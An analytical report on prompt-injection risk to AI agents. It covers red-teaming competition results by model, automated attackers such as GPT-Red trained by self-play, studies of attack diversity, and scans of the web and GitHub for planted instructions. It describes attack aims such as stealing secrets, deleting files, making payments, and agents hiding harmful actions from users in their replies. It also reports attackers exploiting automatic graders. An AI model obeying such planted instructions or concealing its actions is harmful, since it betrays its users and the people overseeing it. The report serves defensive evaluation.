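| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Lowest and highest rate for a model | 1.5% and 6.5% | 0.5% and 8.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the 2026 results and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. The overall rates at the two events were similar, but the models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed between them, so the similarity does not show that agents stayed equally vulnerable.

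In most of the newer scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Dziemian and colleagues added this condition because users tend to read only the reply, not the long record of tool calls behind it. The condition makes the headline rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Disclosure is useful to a company, but it doesn't undo harm such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. The more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

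Other rules made the attackers' work easier than it would be in practice. Entrants could read the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to bring about. An outsider would have to guess or discover much of this. The organisers also asked suppliers to switch off any extra filters that normally screen a model's input and output. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn. That is fair given the access entrants had, but a better attack, or one built up over several messages, could exceed those rates.

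The ranking of models is more trustworthy than the rates. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others, and the order stayed broadly the same. These attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had proposed the competition and commented on its design, so its models' good results call for some caution. However, the hidden names and automatic judging left little room for favouritism.

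Buyers can't rely on a model's general ability instead of these tests. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science exam was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Success rates also varied by type of application. Across all models, 4.8% of attempts succeeded against agents that call tools, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer screen and 2.5% against coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on computer screens was 16.2%, nearly twice its rate with tools.

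Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they used transcripts from real coding tools, which may resemble what the models saw in safety training. If so, results from the more artificial scenarios overstate the danger, and attacks should succeed less often in the next competition as its scenarios become more realistic.

In the reruns, the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that chooses a weaker model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against a stronger one.

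CAISI, the NIST centre, helped with the method of analysis and concluded that competitions are a valuable way to assess leading models, mainly because these models increasingly withstand the known attacks in fixed tests, while human entrants keep inventing new ones. CAISI also thinks the comparisons can help organisations judge the risks of different models before adopting one, and it will use the competition data to improve its own tests. CAISI was a partner in the work, so its assessment is not independent, but its conclusion is modest because it does not depend on the success rates matching those of real attacks.

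### What happens over many attempts

Even at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 39% chance of at least one success, by the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 8.5%, ten attempts give a 59% chance.

However, the attempts in a competition are not independent, partly because some scenarios are easier to break than others. Entrants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If they had spread their attempts evenly and the other 24 scenarios were completely safe, the success rate in the 13 weak scenarios would be about 1.4% per attempt, and 100 attempts on one of them would have a 76% chance of breaking it. Averaged over all 37 scenarios, the chance would be 27% rather than 39%. A company cannot tell from the average whether its own application resembles a weak scenario or a strong one.

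Even the 24 unbroken scenarios may not be safe. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 320 per scenario if entrants had divided them equally. A true success rate of nearly 1% is still compatible with 320 failures in a row.

The 50 most active attackers accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for attacks on tool-using agents, but an interval that narrow is justified only if the attempts are independent. A different 50 people might have produced a noticeably different rate.

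Many attempts were also near-copies of one another. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one changed word counted as new. Among the successful attacks they kept for reruns, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 that differed only slightly, all submitted by one person. Together, these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that red teams in general may likewise report many successes that are one attack repeated. A client who receives a report of 500 successful injections should ask how many different weaknesses they represent.

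An entrant can learn from a failed attempt and change the next one. For several models, the count of successes rose sharply at certain points, probably because someone had found an effective approach and reused it. An attacker who learns along the way could therefore do better over a hundred attempts than the formula predicts.

Chance also affects individual results. The organisers judged each attack only once during the competition. When they later repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Some attempts they recorded as failures would presumably have succeeded if repeated.

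The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate Gray Swan test, in which strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, as the formula assumes, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The formula therefore gives a reasonable estimate for ten attempts but one that is much too high for 100, by which point most of the easy targets have fallen and the rest are hard. The single-attempt rate was also about nine times the 0.5% from the competition, which counted weak attacks as well as strong ones.

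### From a success rate to a company's risk

The number of hijackings a company should expect is roughly the number of outside texts its agents read, times the share that contain an attack, times the share of attacks that work. Competitions measure only the share of attacks that work. Dziemian and colleagues rightly point out that even a low rate matters for an agent that processes thousands of outside texts a day, but most of those texts are harmless.

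If each attack has a 0.5% chance of success, an assistant that reads 10,000 outside messages a day would be hijacked on average about once every 200 days if one message in 10,000 contained an attack, and about once every two days if one in 100 did. Competition entrants attack to win prizes, so their activity can't be used to estimate the share of real messages that contain attacks. Measurements of the public web are a better source for that estimate.

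An attacker does not have to keep trying the same company, either. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. Each recipient sees one message, which is much less conspicuous than a thousand attempts on one inbox.

Competition organisers also determine what harm is possible, since they give each agent the tools it needs to do the damage. In a real company, the possible harm depends on what the assistant's account can access, which the company can establish only by testing its own permissions.

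Competitions also do not test whether anyone would notice an attack. A program or a language model checks the agent's reply for signs of the attack. This is a useful stand-in for an inattentive user, but no person does the checking and no security team watches the logs. Entrants can fail hundreds of times without consequences, whereas a real attacker's failures might set off an alarm.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

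After a competition, the organisers usually turn the best attacks into a fixed test that developers can run on later models. Zou and colleagues kept 4,700 attacks from the 2025 challenge for this purpose. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most models did so in close to 100% when given ten. These rates are much higher than those in the challenge because the test contains only attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

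Such tests quickly become outdated. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes an automated attacker, states that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A high score may mean that a model is hard to hijack, or only that its developer has dealt with older attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers who adapt to a defence do much better than fixed test sets suggest.

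Newer models differ widely in their resistance to prompt injection, and the best have become far harder to hijack, at least on attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions. Gray Swan tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 of these attacks across 37 scenarios. According to Anthropic, the chance of a successful attack was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, it was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most other models.

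The comparison has some weaknesses. Anthropic leaves out models that entrants had attacked in the recent competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This is fair to the models, but it means that none of the attacks were designed for the models being compared, whereas a real attacker can design one for the target. Some of Anthropic's general safety filters were also on during the test, and in 23% of runs they passed the request to an older Claude model, although attacks succeeded about as often in those runs.

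Anthropic also had Gray Swan test the model with an automated attacker that had been trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without Anthropic's specific safeguards against prompt injection, 9.3% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. On the fixed test, the rate for coding had been 0.3% even with 15 attempts. With the safeguards, 2.1% of the automated attacker's attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 18 scenarios.

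Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, since real attackers can't practise on the exact scenarios, and they risk detection with each attempt. Even so, the two tests differ in how they rank the models as well as in the size of the risk they measure. On the fixed test, Claude Fable 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 5, which had an attack success rate of 4.8% with 15 attempts. Against the trained attacker, Claude Opus 5 did better, with 2.7% of attempts succeeding. The fixed test covers more than coding, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable, but a company that chose between the models on that test alone could easily pick the wrong one for its programmers.

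A long run of failed attacks is also inconclusive if the attackers are not very good. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts, but still advises against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. At the 95% confidence level, 6,000 failures imply a success rate below about 0.05% for further attempts of the same kind, but this limit does not apply to attackers with more sophisticated methods.

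The supply of good attackers may be shrinking. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the contests began in September 2024, clever entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A fall in success rates from one competition to the next could therefore reflect less skilled attackers as well as stronger models.

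Gray Swan's newest competition, with $300,000 in prizes, released new indirect-injection scenarios weekly until 2 November 2026. Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on the public platform now has its guardrails in place, whereas the organisers of the earlier competition had asked suppliers to turn their filters off. The new competition's attack success rates should therefore be closer to what a customer would experience, but a drop from the earlier rates would not prove that the models themselves had improved.

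## Automated attackers compared with human testers

An automated attacker is a program that sends an input to an AI application, observes the response, and tries again. It can run overnight and repeat a test every time the application changes, while few organisations could afford to have people repeat tests that often. In the two best-known comparisons, automated attackers succeeded far more often than human ones, but neither comparison gave both sides the same chance to succeed.

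### What the tools do

Several automated testing tools are free. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit that security teams use to build their own tests, including ones in which a language model writes the attacks. Nvidia's garak tests a model against many known attacks and reports which ones worked. Promptfoo is aimed more at developers, who can use it to check a whole application whenever they change it.

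A scan with known attacks is quick and easy to repeat, but it has the weaknesses of any fixed test. Other programs use each response to decide what to try next. OpenAI built one to test its web-browsing agent. The program sends a draft attack to a simulator, receives a full record of what the agent would have done, and revises the draft several times before finalising it.

In another experiment, OpenAI gave the same attacking model a fixed number of tries, either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each failure. The model broke more of the test cases when it could learn from its failures, and the advantage was clearest when it had many tries.

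### The Crucible study

Crucible is a free practice site, run by the company Dreadnode, where people attack AI systems built for the purpose. In a typical challenge, the user has to get a chatbot to reveal a secret or make a model with tool access run a forbidden command. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues at Dreadnode analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

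Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Both figures count each user-challenge pair once, however many attempts the user made. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

The abstract states that 5.2% of users employed automation, while the body of the paper gives 3% to 5%. The 5.2% figure seems to describe pairings rather than people, since users automated in 347 of the roughly 6,600 pairings in the data, or 5.2%.

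Users who automated their attacks may simply have been better attackers. Users chose whether to write a script, and Mulla and colleagues did not adjust for skill. The site supplied sample code, which made automation a little easier. But over 40% of users never solved anything, and someone who sets up a program to attack a chatbot probably has more experience than the average visitor and is certainly more committed.

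The method of sorting users adds to the problem. Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the logs who was using a script, and the number of requests was one of their main clues. They began by labelling sessions of ten requests or fewer as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated. People who gave up after a few tries therefore counted as manual failures, so the study partly compares persistent users with casual ones. In more than half of the 347 automated pairings, the user had also worked by hand, so some solutions counted as automated may have come from manual attempts.

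The choice of challenges does not seem to explain the gap. Automation had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, although often based on fewer than ten users. By a rough calculation from the results for each challenge, manual users would have solved about 48% if they had tackled the same mix of challenges as those who automated, which is almost exactly the share they did solve.

Automation clearly increased the number of attempts. Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The higher figure can't apply to all 868 sessions they classed as automated, because that would come to about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the study. The total implies an average closer to 70 per automated session, still about nine times the manual figure. One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would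 have stopped.

Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since people are unlikely to write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes.

A fair test would give the same people a script for some challenges, chosen at random, and have them attack the rest by hand. Without such a test, the study shows that persistent, technically able users do well with automation, but not how much of their success the automation caused. The results are also dated, since most of the targets ran on models such as GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Users entered their attacks directly, so the study has little bearing on instructions planted in an email.

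### GPT-Red and the human entrants

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much more powerful attacker. OpenAI trained this language model by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and a defender earned one when it resisted the attack and still finished its task. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the equivalent stage of its recent commercial models.

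OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by rebuilding the scenarios from the indirect-injection competition reported in March 2026, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red attacked successfully in 84% of scenarios, and the human testers in 13%. Both had the same scenarios and goals, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

OpenAI does not explain how it counted the human successes. The most likely explanation is that the 13% is an average over individual attacks or individual entrants. It can't be the share of all human attempts that worked, because no model in the competition had an attack success rate above 8.5%. It is probably not the share of scenarios that the entrants broke as a group either, because they broke even the most resistant model in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%).

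Another of OpenAI's results supports this reading. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target, and did much better once it could test its drafts. GPT-Red could also test its drafts, and OpenAI's testing software can return the target's whole course of action, comments from judging models and the probabilities the target gave to individual tokens. Competition entrants could also try repeatedly, but if the 13% is an average over single attacks, it doesn't measure their success over repeated attempts.

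Practice on the target therefore explains part of the gap. Training explains some of the rest, because GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of trial runs. GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5, so it may already have practised on GPT-5.1.

It is harder to judge how much effort the humans made, because OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent. The competition's entrants also spread their attempts over 13 models for a share of a modest prize fund. Highly skilled people with enough time can do far better than 13%, as the winners of Gray Swan's 2025 challenge did, although against older models. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-Red beats a typical competition entry by a wide margin, but it doesn't establish that GPT-Red would beat a good professional with a month to spend on one application. OpenAI states in a footnote that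 GPT-Red is not universally better than human testers.

GPT-Red has also worked outside the competition scenarios. OpenAI set it against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to complete harder ones.

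OpenAI reports that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or build up over several messages, but doesn't report how much worse it is at them. A company whose assistant reads scanned documents or holds long conversations shouldn't assume that this kind of testing has covered those attacks.

### What training against GPT-Red achieved

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models harder to hijack, and used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. That earlier model had probably trained against predecessors of GPT-Red, so the comparison may understate what the whole programme achieved. However, the test does not cover indirect injection, which is the main danger for an email assistant.

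OpenAI tested GPT-Red's indirect injections against successive models in the competition scenarios. GPT-Red's success rate across attempts fell with each release, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives about 3.8% for the stronger injections. OpenAI ran the test without the extra safeguards around its commercial products, so a real attacker's success rate should be lower.

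These results come from testing a model with the same attacker that helped to train it, so a low attack success rate may partly reflect the model's training on similar attacks. OpenAI checked for this by excluding some material from training, including the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and all coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests using the excluded material. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but the model is clearly weaker against attacks and in settings that were not part of its training.

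GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in the competition's dataset. One attack appeared to succeed, but that was a grading mistake. The attacks date from the previous year and targeted older models, so the result is a poor guide to what people could do with new attacks.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that make an agent copy the attack into its own emails or files. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that this happened only in simulation and that the published examples involve one agent rather than a chain.

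GPT-Red is for internal use only, so a company that wants its own assistant tested has to choose among human testers, public tools and commercial services. Sellers of commercial services often advertise how many successful attacks they have found.

### Quantity against variety

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks is more useful to the defender. The study ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded at least once on 33%.

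He and his colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen. They used 40 new tasks and reported the result for whichever method did best. The attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, which makes four pairs of results. The last column of the table gives the results for PIPETTE, their own attack program.

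| Model and training method | PISmith's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, learning from rewards | 19 of 40 hijacked | 11 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good examples | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, learning from rewards | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, copying good examples | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker model in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large; the others are one or two tasks. For Llama-8B, the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those comparisons are a poor test of the effect of size.

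Even the gap between 19 and 11 could be due to chance. If the two results came from independent samples, the difference of 20 percentage points would be about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This estimate is rough because both copies faced the same 40 tasks, and a proper calculation would require data on which tasks each copy failed. Training the same model again could also give a different result.

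The 40 tasks were not typical either, because He and colleagues chose ones where simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected Qwen3-4B. Hijacking rates across a full range of tasks would probably be lower.

He and colleagues think repetition explains the result. An attack program that is rewarded for each success can keep earning rewards by using one working technique on task after task with different wording. Both programs include a penalty or bonus meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in the text rather than in the technique, so rewording an attack is enough to avoid the penalty or earn the bonus. A model trained on the collection might learn to resist only a few techniques, even if the collection contains thousands of attacks.

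To check this, He and colleagues used language models to describe the technique in each successful attack, group similar descriptions and score, from 0 to 1, how well the groups accounted for unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for a successful attack that its earlier techniques don't explain, reached about 0.6.

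The explanation is plausible, but the study does not prove it. Nobody has checked the automatic grades against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not present lack of variety as the only cause. PIPETTE had the largest collection, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B, and produced the most resistant models, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. PIPETTE also drew on 12 practice tasks at each step, compared with four for the other two programs, which could explain some of the benefit.

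OpenAI had the same problem while developing GPT-Red. When it trained an attacker against a single defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, likewise argues that testers should look for substantially different attacks instead of maximising one success rate. Three groups reached similar conclusions with different methods, which is better evidence than the 40 tasks alone.

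### What a count tells a buyer

A large number of successful attacks proves that an application has weaknesses, but not how many. Near-copies like those in the competitions raise the count, and so do extra tries and extra tasks. In the PIPETTE study, PISmith made about 16,000 tries and RL-Hammer about 32,000, yet PISmith had more successes and therefore a higher success rate (45% against 13%). A buyer comparing success rates instead of counts would still have picked PISmith, whose attacks proved less useful for training.

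That study measured how well attacks work as training material, which matters most to companies that train models. For a company that only wants to know whether its email assistant is safe, one serious attack may be enough to justify removing the assistant's permission to send mail, and another thousand versions of it would add nothing. The danger for this company lies in techniques that the program never tried. The useful results are the number of distinct techniques that worked, the number of different tasks they affected, and the techniques that the testers tried without success.

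A vendor that uses attacks to improve an application should also report how much ordinary work the application still completes. When He and colleagues used RL-Hammer's collection to train Llama-8B to copy good examples, attackers could hijack it in only six of the 40 tasks, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%. PIPETTE's full training method avoided this loss.

Human judgement is most valuable before and after the automated attack. People or other software gave GPT-Red and the programs in the PIPETTE study a goal and a place to insert the attack. An outside program cannot determine which harms matter most to a particular company. OpenAI says in a footnote on GPT-Red that people may also find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has missed. The comparison with competition entrants could not measure people's ability to do this, because its scenarios were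 fixed.

Someone also has to check which reported successes are real. A program that earns rewards from an automatic grader will exploit the grader's mistakes if it can. OpenAI found that its automated attackers commonly exploited ambiguities in the test rules, and it had to add checks to reject attacks that changed things a real attacker could not reach. A buyer should therefore expect a person to have read at least a sample of the attacks, confirmed that they did harm and grouped those that rely on the same weakness. Microsoft's red team also considers human judgement essential.

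Mulla and colleagues recommend that people look for promising approaches and use programs to work through the variations. Their own figures only weakly support this. Users who combined manual and automated work solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. The mixed group may have turned to scripts after failing by hand, in which case it faced the harder problems, but the data can't show whether this happened.

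Cost is the stronger reason to combine automated attackers with human testers. An experienced tester is too expensive to bring back for every change of model. The tester can instead choose the scenarios and examine the first results, and a program can then repeat the attacks after every update. The tester needs to return only when the results change or the assistant gains a new tool or permission.

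## Prompt injection found on the public web

Competitions and automated attackers show how often an attack works once a model reads it. Companies also need to know how often their agents will encounter one, so several research teams have searched the public web for planted instructions. They found thousands, but most were jokes, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI crawlers away, and few resembled the attacks that testers use.

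### How researchers search

Most of these studies use Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. For a study published in April 2026, Google searched the archive for pages containing phrases common in known injections. It then used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of each suspicious passage and assess whether the passage looked out of place on the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

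The later steps matter because security researchers often write about prompt injection, and their articles quote the phrases that attacks use. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched for 3,963 phrases, reviewed the matches largely by hand, and rejected more than half of those from Common Crawl. A model can't replace the human reviewers. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Their model labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but reviewers confirmed only 32 and found 11 more that the model had put in another category.

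This kind of web search misses a lot. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers, which excludes most social media. It contains no email or private documents, which are most of what an office assistant reads. Searching for known phrases also misses injections that use unusual wording, are written in many other languages or appear inside images.

The published counts are minimums, partly because a website could show an injection only to AI agents and send the archive a clean page. Some sites can already distinguish AI agents from other visitors. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) found 139 sites whose replies recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot.

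### How much there is, and what it is for

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion Common Crawl URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) and confirmed 12,075 injections, or about 10 per million URLs. These were on only 285 hosts, about one in 87,000. Their total of 15,387 also includes 3,312 injections from targeted searches of two other databases, so dividing it by 1.2 billion would overstate the rate.

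Even these figures mostly count repeated injections, so a large total may be the work of a few people, as with the near-copies in competitions. The researchers sorted the injections by wording into 363 templates, and 54 of them accounted for 95% of the total. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the affected hosts in the combined data, perhaps because their owners had copied the same server settings. Another appeared 1,463 times on two hosts.

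| What the text tries to do | Type | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI or spoil its output | Offensive | 8,894 |
| Promote a product, source or person | Offensive | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | Offensive | 13 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | Defensive | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI bots | Defensive | 3,096 |
| Unclear | Neither | 2,632 |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because one injection can have several purposes. The number of offensive injections is therefore between 8,894 and 10,428 (58% to 68% of the total), and the number of defensive ones is between 4,093 and 7,189 (27% to 47%).

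Most of the injections classed as "offensive" are fairly mild. 8,469 ask for corrupted output, such as random or endlessly repeated words, and only 157 try to get an AI system to run a damaging command. Many are probably protests against AI companies that collect web content, since site operators had planted about 80% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites and crawlers were the main target.

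Google found a similar mix of pranks, search manipulation, attempts to deter AI crawlers and harmless guidance for AI summaries. One deterrent sent crawlers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and others tried to delete files. Google considered these crude and attributed most of them to individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

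Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no count for either month, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also does not say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive, which varies from month to month. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work. That is plausible, but the 32% figure is weak evidence for it.

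A later scan also found that most injection attempts were pranks. Andrews examined 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl, looking only at headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. Nearly all of the 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI systems were pointing them to other resources. Thirty sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks.

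### Cases from security companies

*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 separate injection attempts meant to get an AI reviewer to approve it. The number of attempts suggests that whoever wrote the page was much more determined than the usual prankster. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had got past an ad-checking system in use.

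Unit 42 describes 12 more cases, including attempts to promote a fake betting site, force a purchase and delete a database. The most common aims across all its detections were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%), but Unit 42 doesn't state how many detections these percentages are based on. It rates severity by the action requested because it can rarely see whether an attack worked, so a one-line request to delete a database is rated critical even if no model would follow it.

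Forcepoint, another security company, published ten cases in April 2026 in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. They include attempts to obtain a secret key, delete files and send a $5,000 payment. The site with the payment request is also on Unit 42's list. At least two of the ten look more like protests or jokes than attacks, since they also ask for absurd things, such as an irrelevant poem.

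Google's account of individual site owners fits the evidence better than Sewani's argument that templates shared between sites suggest "organized tooling" rather than isolated experiments. People copy jokes and website code from one another without organisation, and Khodayari and colleagues, with far more data, found extensive reuse but no evidence of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

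However, there are signs of criminal interest. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Some attempts are in places that a web scan would not reach. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a script on the company's own hosting platform that contained thousands of lines meant to convince AI code reviewers that the script was harmless.

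### Rarer but better-aimed attacks on GitHub

GitHub is more tempting to attackers than an ordinary website. Anyone with an account can report a bug in a public project, and the project's AI agents often read the report, sometimes with keys that let them change the code. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents, so their search did not depend on known phrases.

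They found 2,281 hidden messages to AI systems, or 16 per million items. Only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Two-thirds of the messages came from projects coordinating their own agents. These accounted for most of the growth between June and September 2026, when the overall rate rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new items. Attacks showed no clear trend, with 15 in June, 11 from a single account, and four in September.

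The attacks were rare but often carefully aimed. Twenty-four of the 43 targeted a particular agent the project was running, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers must have read the project's public configuration. The most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal keys or other secrets. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers favour for proving that an attack worked, so some of the attackers may have been researchers. Those services can also receive real secrets, so Nakibly and Babo counted all six.

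### Whether test attacks are realistic

The injections found on the web seldom work. Khodayari and colleagues selected 100 and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial closed models. Some trials failed only because the page was too long for the model, and an agent with tools might behave differently from a model writing a summary. Nakibly and Babo replayed the GitHub attacks against one small, fast model, which carried out 19% of them. None worked once the hidden comments had been removed.

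Attacks built for a specific target are far more effective than the injections found on the public web. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney) describes a Forcepoint laboratory test in which hidden text took over an unprotected email summariser every time. Competition entrants and programs such as GPT-Red can revise their attacks after each failure, whereas most web injections are fixed text. Many web injections are also old. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had copied a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

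This gap could mean that exercises exaggerate the present danger. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages a day, chosen at random from Common Crawl. At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found, it would find a page with a planted instruction about once every 12 days. It would find an instruction to run a damaging command or reveal a secret only about once every two or three years, and would probably ignore it. A test report that gives an 80% success rate without mentioning this could easily lead a company to spend money on the wrong problem.

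The opposite reading is that exercises prepare a company for attacks that a web scan can't detect. Someone who wants a particular company's files can email its assistant, which is more direct than posting an injection on a public page and leaves nothing in Common Crawl. Attackers can also steer agents to a page by sending a link or raising the page's search ranking, so agents don't encounter pages at random. The GitHub study supports this view, because the attackers there tailored their work once they had a valuable agent within reach.

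The second reading is more useful for deciding what an exercise should include, and the first is more useful for interpreting the result. A successful test proves that a capable attacker could do the damage, but not that anyone is trying. The web scans provide some evidence of how often people try on public pages, but almost none for email, which matters more to most companies.

### Choosing a scenario

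Companies should start by testing systems that read text whose author would gain from misleading the AI. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found injections in about 1% of résumés, roughly a thousand times the rate for web pages. Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 injections promoting job candidates in their dataset, presumably because applicants send résumés to employers rather than posting them on the web. A company that uses AI to screen applicants should therefore test its screening tool before a tool that summarises news articles. Systems that review advertisements, product listings or bug reports from strangers are also worth testing early.

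Testers could then run the scenario at two levels. The first would use simple, generic injections like those already on the web, and an application that fails it needs immediate attention. The second would use an attack tailored to the application, to find out what a determined attacker could achieve. Reporting the results separately would keep readers from mistaking a high success rate at the second level for the everyday risk.

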